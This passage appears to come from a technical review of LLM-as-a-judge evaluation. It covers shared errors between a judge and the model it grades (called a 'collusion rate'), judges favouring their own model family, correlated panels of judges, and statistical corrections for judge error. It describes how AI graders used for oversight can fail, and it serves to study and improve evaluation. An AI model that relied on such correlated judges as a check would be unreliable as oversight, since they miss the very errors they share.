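AUC = (1 + c − ρ) / 2

A rise of ten points in ρ therefore costs as much as a loss of ten points in competence.

A judge can have a high ρ without favouring anyone. Suppose a model grades its own answers to one question. It reaches the correct answer in half of its attempts, the same tempting wrong answer in 40%, and a different wrong answer each time in the remaining 10%. Four fifths of its wrong answers are the tempting one, and it will reach that answer again 40% of the time when it re-solves the question as a judge. So ρ is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the AUC is 0.59. An equally competent judge whose mistakes never matched the model's would have an AUC of 0.75.

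### Working back from published results

Chen and colleagues call ρ the collusion rate. They do not measure it, but rearranging the formula gives ρ = 1 + c − 2 × AUC. The table applies this to their published figures. The results depend on the re-solving model being right, and any other cause of a lower AUC is also counted as shared error.

| Questions | Judge | Competence | AUC | Implied ρ | ρ if errors were evenly spread |
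|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.735 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.489 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-8B | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics | MiMo-7B | 0.11 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

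On the factual questions, Haiku was grading its own answers. The formula implies that it repeated the mistake in about 37% of the wrong answers, while Sonnet did so in about 10%. That would explain why Haiku was the worse judge despite being the better solver.

The difference between the two values of ρ is uncertain. The competence figures seem to come from small samples, which alone would give each ρ a standard error of about 0.09. Random variation in the scores could also produce both AUCs without any shared mistakes, if it reversed the order of 29% of Haiku's pairs and 8% of Sonnet's. And the within-question AUC uses only questions that Haiku sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Its competence on those questions is probably closer to 0.5 than to 0.633, and at 0.5 its ρ would be 0.23.

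On mathematics, the AUCs are evidence of shared mistakes. If a judge got every five-option question wrong and its errors fell evenly on the four wrong options, it would accept no correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.375. That is the lowest AUC that independent, evenly spread errors can produce, but DeepSeek-V4-flash and Qwen-7B scored 0.31 and 0.32.

Those are marginal AUCs, but the limit applies to them too if the judge only accepts or rejects. A judge that gives scores could fall below it by giving higher scores to questions that look hard. Sampling error could also explain the distance below 0.375. It is less likely to explain Qwen-7B's result, because a judge with its competence of 21% should have had an AUC of about 0.51. The most likely explanation is that the wrong options, which seem to have been written to mislead, attracted both Haiku and the judges.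 This method is rough, since it gives MiMo-7B a negative ρ, which is impossible for a probability.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why judges did worse than chance on hard questions with three or four options. A judge that always answers three-option questions wrong accepts none of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.25. They did not see worse-than-chance results on open-ended mathematics questions or ten-option knowledge questions, where two wrong answers are less likely to match.

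### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues separates the effects of the question, the answering model and the judge. It used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language, drawn from 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o and 14 open models answered every question 64 times, and the average share of correct answers measured a question's difficulty. The same models then judged a sample of these answers, chosen so that half were correct where possible.

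Easier questions made judges more likely to accept correct answers but had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. However, two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering also became better at rejecting wrong answers as questions got easier.

Judges missed more of the stronger models' mistakes, and this wasn't only because those models fail on harder problems. Qwen2.5-72B caught far fewer of Qwen3-32B's mistakes than of Llama-3.1-8B's in a comparison that used only problems every model had got wrong at least once. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had another model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws became rarer as the answering models got stronger.

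A weaker answering model can therefore gain more from a judge than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 points below that of Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points.

The judge's own problem-solving ability correlated most strongly with its balanced accuracy on questions of medium difficulty, at above 0.9. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even for the best solvers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their scores as judges differed by about 0.1. A model can solve a problem and still miss a subtle error in another solution. "Hard" here means hard for the models of 2024 and early 2025, so a current judge would probably level off on harder problems.

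### When the weaker model is right

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found a related problem in mathematics. They had eight open models answer problems from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice algebra set AQUA-RAT, and judge the answers. The judge saw two worked answers and had to say whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct.

When exactly one of the two answers was correct, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the set. Its accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct answer came from the stronger of the two answering models. When the correct answer came from the weaker model, judges were often right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than choosing among the four verdicts at random.

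Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the style. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from the words in the two answers or from the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time.

That doesn't show that style drives the verdicts. If a judge's verdict is "both correct" most of the time, a program that always predicts "both correct" will also do well, and word choice can reflect the mathematics as well as the style. Shared mistakes could also explain the verdicts. A question that the stronger model gets wrong and the weaker one gets right is likely to mislead capable models, including the judge. To test this, we would need to know whether the judge made the same error when it solved the question itself.

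Either way, a bias towards the stronger model does little harm when the aim is to identify the better model. The larger judges consistently picked the better of two models, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for more than 90% of model pairs. The bias does more harm when the aim is to pick the right answer. Following Llama 3.1 70B's choices improved on the better model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on average, and following Qwen2.5-14B's choices improved on it by 0.9. A majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own answer worked at least as well on average for all four larger judges.

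### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another developer, but how much this helps depends on how different the two models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, where questions have four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

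The shared-error rate, ρ, is the probability that the judge is wrong when the candidate is, multiplied by the probability that their wrong answers match. If a judge has a 40% chance of solving a four-option question and the two models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, ρ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the AUC is 0.52. If the errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, the AUC would be 0.60. Ordinary levels of agreement between models can therefore remove most of the signal from a moderately competent judge.

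Using a judge from a different developer removes only a small part of this agreement on errors. After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

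The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which is how a re-solving judge would grade. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted mistakes that it shared. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Such a judge would understate how much a new model has improved.

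In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges without an answer key grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models were from their answers to the multiple-choice versions, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. When the researchers also controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

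For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% compared with 41%). Part of this apparent favouritism could come from the difference in format, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect guide to how many free-text answers were right. But the correlation appeared for every judge, including Gemma and Mistral models, so it isn't specific to one model family.

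Some pairs of models share far more mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one was wrong. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

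Part of that range reflects how accurate the models are, since two strong models are rarely wrong together. Tieman and Markou corrected for this and tried to predict the rest from the models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of replies together, as a zip program would, and measured how much space the shared patterns saved. On all ten benchmarks, models whose replies had less in common by this measure also tended to share fewer mistakes. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Comparing the meaning of the replies did not help by itself. A developer who has labelled questions can measure shared mistakes directly, which should be more reliable than either method.

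### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge is most similar to the model it grades when the two are the same model. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, knowledge and programming. Because the researchers knew which answers were right, they could tell when a model's preference for its own answer was justified.

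The strongest models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When exactly one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose that answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

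The 86% could also arise if Qwen2.5-72B solved each problem again and repeated its mistakes, without recognising or favouring its own work. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect, which fits this explanation, since it gives the judge another chance to find the right answer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared judges grading their own answers, answers from their own model family and answers from other families, across 37 models and nine benchmarks. It measured how much accuracy improved when only the answers the judge accepted were kept. The improvement was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

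This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using a judge from another family. A strong model judging itself sees only a strong model's mistakes, while the answers from other families include many from weak models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Given the results of Zhou, Xu and colleagues, we would expect much the same pattern even if judges had no bias towards their own family. Self-checking also complicates the comparison. Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their answers, so the remaining mistakes had survived one check by the same model. More direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the judge's own, even across families.

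*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares how different judges treat the same family's answers, which avoids the problem that some models answer better than others. Every family it tested received more support from its own judge than from other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight medical answers placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Both studies measure preference, so they don't show how often a judge would accept a wrong answer from its own family.

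Giving the judge an external standard seems to reduce self-preference. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), judges had the reference answer and showed little of it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found none when judges followed a detailed rubric. Its 5.6 Luna judges gave their own model's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, and its Sonnet 5 judges gave 0.861 and 0.864. But criteria are not always enough, since the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had five and still favoured their own answers.

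### Does a panel of judges solve the problem?

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake, but not a mistake that most of them share. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r = 0 this is n, and with r = 1 it is 1. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to judges choosing the better of two responses. The table shows their results on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

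| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from different developers, but combining them adds little. Adding the open models to the six stronger judges doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to and raised the accuracy of its vote by 1.5 points. The three strongest judges alone still did better, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges.

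Wrong labels may explain much of the correlation among the strong judges. If 4% of the pairs had the wrong label and each judge were right 96% of the time, independently of the others, each would appear to be right about 92% of the time. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because nearly all the judges would be marked wrong on every mislabelled pair. The same assumptions give a correlation of about 0.10 between a strong judge and a small open one, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured. They found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their open judges, but wrong labels matter much more when judges make few real errors.

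*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how two statements relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On the three sets of questions, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

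The judges' unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seemed. On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors were independent, judges this accurate would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these questions also divided the human annotators, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Comparing the panel with its best member assumes that the developer knows which judge is best. On Kohli's first set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel, so a panel is still a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labelled answers to compare judges with.

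A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions directly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%.

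## How can a judge be tested before it is trusted with a domain?

A judge's published results may not hold for new questions, so a developer has to test it on a sample from the domain itself. This procedure is based on the one that Chen and colleagues used:

1. Draw questions at random from the real domain, in the format that the judge will face.
2. Have the model to be graded answer each question several times, with its usual instructions and settings.
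3. Label every answer right or wrong, using an answer key or people who can't see the judge's scores.
4. Have the judge score every answer without the key.
5. Calculate the within-question AUC, counting every pair of right and wrong answers equally.
6. Resample the questions to see how much the AUC could vary by chance.

The judge should have the same instructions in the test as in later use. A developer who has used labelled answers to improve those instructions needs new labelled answers for the test, because a judge adjusted to one sample will probably do better on it than on other answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that evaluation tools with LLM judges rarely keep the two sets of answers separate.

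### What the judge has to see

On multiple-choice questions, the judge needs the text of the chosen option. If it is given only a letter such as "C", it can't score right answers above wrong ones, even in a subject it could otherwise judge well. The early version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues gave the judge only the letter, so the judge looked useless.

Checking the raw scores can catch some faults of this kind. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale and sets of identical scores. In a trial comparing two models for coaching dental hygiene students, the researchers also found that some of one model's responses broke off early, which partly explained its lower marks.

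### Why only mixed questions count

Only mixed questions, which have both right and wrong answers, supply pairs for the within-question AUC. If the model gets a question right with probability p and answers it m times independently, the probability that the question is mixed is

1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ

| p | 2 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 83% | 97% |
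| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 10% | 18% |

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. A developer who wants 100 mixed questions, meaning questions that get both right and wrong answers, needs to collect five answers to each of about 244 questions, or 1,220 answers in total. Real questions differ in difficulty, which lowers the share of mixed questions further. Building a test from a strong model's answers therefore takes many answers, even though strong models are often the ones a developer most wants to grade.

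The precision of the result depends largely on the number of mixed questions. The AUC for a single question lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With n equally weighted mixed questions, the standard error is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.10 for 25 questions and 0.05 for 100. In the worst case, it takes about 100 mixed questions to distinguish an AUC of 0.6 from chance.

If an answer key exists, a program can label the answers first, and the judge needs to score only the mixed questions for this purpose. Estimates of the judge's true positive and true negative rates should still include the other questions, because in practice it will grade answers to all of them.

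### Resampling by question

The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the experiment. For a test with 200 questions, a program draws 200 of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers to each drawn question and recalculates the AUC. The program repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

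Drawing individual answers instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow. A question with three right and two wrong answers gives six pairs, and one mistake about the question may cause the judge to get all six wrong, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

Even the correct version can mislead when the sample is small. Arawjo simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals for samples that small. The resulting software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels. The simulations did not cover the within-question AUC, but the same caution seems sensible for a test with only a few dozen mixed questions.

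Chen and colleagues pass a judge if the whole interval for its AUC lies above 0.5. This is a low standard, since a judge with an AUC of 0.55 would pass if the test were large enough.

### What cheaper tests can rule out

In a competence test, the judge answers the questions itself. This requires an answer key but no labelled answers from the model it will grade. Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they often overstate competence.

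On multiple-choice questions, this test can rule a judge out. If the judge solves only about 20% of five-option questions, which is chance, the re-solving model predicts no useful signal. Chen and colleagues apply this rule only if the judge's competence would stay near chance even with the help of reading a candidate answer. The test also needs about 150 questions to distinguish Sonnet's 26.7% from 20% by two standard errors.

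A good result on this test is not enough to trust a judge, as MiMo-7B's near-chance AUC on GPQA-Diamond shows. When answers are free text, the floor is close to zero, so the test rules out almost no judges.

Comparing judges with each other doesn't require an answer key. DeShong and colleagues compared three judges that run on local computers with two commercial ones. On six of seven measures, they found no clear difference between how well two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. Their rule keeps a judge when the data show no clear difference, which is more likely in a small sample. They also point out that judges can agree and all be wrong, and no dental expert had graded the responses. Such a comparison can reduce the number of judges that experts have to check, but experts still have to check those that remain.

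### Estimating a model's accuracy

A developer may want to use the share of answers a judge accepts as a measure of accuracy. That share depends on the judge's error rates as well as on p, the true share of right answers. Solving the relation between them for p gives

p = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

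Suppose a lenient judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.2, and accepts 84% of one model's answers and 85% of another's. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.04/0.1 = 40% for the first model and 0.05/0.1 = 50% for the second, so a one-point gap in acceptance corresponds to a ten-point gap in accuracy.

Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error by ten. If the developer measured the TNR on 100 wrong answers, its standard error is 0.04. An observed pass rate of 84% would imply a true accuracy of 0% if the TNR were one standard error lower, at 0.16, and 57% if it were one standard error higher, at 0.24. The developer can tell from the formula that this judge's pass rates are misleading, but can't use it to get a usable estimate of true accuracy.

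Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for error in both the judged and labelled samples. They find that for a better judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide when the judge accepts 30% of answers. This case is unusually easy because the judge would accept 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong, so the estimated share of correct answers is zero and the interval can only extend upwards.

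If the same judge accepts 70% of answers, the true accuracy is 67%. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen answers people would have to label to get a 95% interval of plus or minus five points. These numbers come from the published variance formulas and assume the judge can mark an unlimited number of other answers.

| Method | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| Correction with TPR and TNR | 555 |
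| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | 340 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 210 |

The correction therefore does worse here than leaving the judge out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the condition a judge must meet before the correction can beat human labels alone. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even at the most favourable accuracy, 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of preference comparisons.

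Prediction-powered inference relies less on the judge. Its refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = accuracy on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on other answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

The data determine the weight λ. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples even the basic version, with λ fixed at 1, varies less than the correction based on the judge's true positive and true negative rates.

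PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels needed by, at most, a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the table, the squared correlation is 0.38, so the number of labels falls by at most 38%. For the lenient judge with a TNR of 0.2, it falls by at most about 2%. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

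Other methods aim to make better use of a small number of labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within a range consistent with the labels. This introduces a small bias but reduces random variation. On toxicity and safety data, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items where the LLM's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

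Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so the risk of approving a model above the limit stays at a chosen level, such as 5%. The test is more likely to approve a model below the limit than a test using human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, every practical method they compared did worse than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates.

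### Comparing two models

A judge's error rates can be measured on labelled answers from one model and reused for another. This saves labelling work but assumes that the rates are the same for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

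| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected, shared error rates | Corrected, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

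In biology, Gemma was the better model, but Qwen came out clearly ahead in the raw verdicts. Correcting with shared error rates widened Qwen's lead, because the correction divides the raw difference by TPR + TNR − 1. If the judge is better than chance, this correction can never change which model is ahead.

Mistral Large's true positive rate plus true negative rate minus 1 (TPR + TNR − 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR + TNR − 1 with an interval for each model, and making weaker claims if the value is low or differs between models.

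This also limits an advantage that Lee, Zeng and colleagues claim for the correction. They show that it remains unbiased when the labelled answers are right more or less often than the answers whose accuracy is being estimated, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. But this holds only if the judge has the same TPR and TNR on both sets of answers, and judges tend to accept a larger share of correct answers on easy questions and miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes. Labelling a random sample of the answers being evaluated avoids the problem, and PPI++ then seems the better choice.

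Statistical tests on a judge's raw verdicts do not protect against its errors. In simulations, Arawjo found that these tests too often reported differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. A plausible reason is that when a judge's errors vary little at random, even a small constant bias looks statistically significant.

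### Ranking uncertainty methods

Uncertainty methods estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right, for example from the probability the model assigned to its words. Researchers often rank these methods by the AUC of their confidence scores. An automatic grader usually marks each answer right or wrong, so its mistakes affect every method's AUC.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Sixty-one used automatic graders, and only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgments. In their own experiment, four small models answered questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty methods using human labels, then again using graders that included exact matching, word overlap and LLM judges.

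The table averages their results over 12 combinations of model and question set (11 in the middle row). With human labels, the best method ranks 1 and the worst ranks 7.

| Grader's F1 against human labels | Rank of the best method | Change in its AUC | Rank of the worst method | Change in its AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.04 | 6.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.1 | −0.09 | 4.9 | +0.04 |
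| Below 0.3 | 4.4 | −0.12 | 4.1 | +0.12 |

With the worst graders, the best method ranked slightly below the worst one on average.

Random errors explain part of this pattern. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader flips each label with probability e,

noisy AUC = AUC × (1 − 2e) + e

If one label in ten is flipped, an AUC of 0.92 falls to 0.84, one of 0.69 falls to 0.65, and one of 0.50 does not change. Better methods lose more, but the ranking of methods stays the same. These figures hold when right and wrong answers are equally common, and the loss is larger otherwise.

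Rankings of confidence methods reverse when a grader's errors depend on the answer. For example, a grader that tends to reject long correct answers penalises any method that is rightly confident about them. Two graders of similar overall quality can therefore penalise different methods. On one set of TriviaQA answers, a word-overlap grader seemed to penalise the confidence the model stated in words, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise the probability of the whole answer. Even graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 could produce noticeably different rankings.

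A judge's AUC or F1 is therefore not enough to approve it for this use. Ilia and Aziz recommend labelling a small sample by hand and checking that the judge ranks the uncertainty methods as the human labels do. They had only 100 labelled answers for each combination. That was enough to separate good graders from bad ones, but some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

The choice of judge can also make a particular method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that one simple method, based on the least probable word fragment in an answer, ranked among the top three in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several LLM judges, and in 50% when they chose the most favourable judge each time. They recommend averaging the AUC over several judges. Using four judges roughly halved its random variation, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

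### Accepting or rejecting changes to a system

A judge that accepts a harmful change to a system does more damage than one that picks the wrong response from several candidates, because the change affects every later answer rather than just one. Chen and colleagues tested how well judges approve changes by letting them decide which of SkillOpt's edited instructions to keep. They compared the judges with the usual check against an answer key and with random decisions.

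The final score is the share of separate test questions that the model answered correctly with the last accepted instructions, averaged over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics. A false accept is a harmful change that was accepted, and a false reject is a helpful change that was rejected.

| Questions | What decided | Within-question AUC | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
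|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | – | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed the test | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed the test | 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random | – | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | – | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed the test | 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

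The judge that passed accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. It finished with a lower score than both random decisions and the judge that had failed. Its runs ranged from 0.800 to 0.850 and the random ones from 0.825 to 0.925, so with three runs each, the difference between them could be chance.

It is still odd that this judge ended with a lower score than random decisions did, even though it made fewer errors of both kinds. One possible reason is that the error rates count every change equally, but one large improvement can matter more than several small ones. SkillOpt also proposed different changes in different runs.

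Chen and colleagues conclude that the test predicts which kind of error a judge will make, but not how well the system will end up. The evidence for this is weak, because only one judge passed. They also don't report how many harmful changes that judge was shown. If there were ten, a judge that accepts a quarter of harmful changes would have a 6% chance of rejecting them all.

The result on mathematics is a clearer warning. The judge had an AUC below 0.5, and its two runs (0.225 and 0.250) both scored below the two random ones (0.325 and 0.375), by about 11 points on average. Even the answer key did barely better than random decisions, so the developer had little to gain from using a judge.

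A judge that passed the test may also get worse once a developer uses its scores to choose which instructions to keep, because the answers can shift towards whatever it scores highly. The developer can check for this by setting aside some labelled questions that aren't used to choose the instructions. After every few accepted changes, the system answers these questions again, and the developer compares its accuracy with the judge's scores. If the scores rise but accuracy does not, the judge is no longer selecting better answers.
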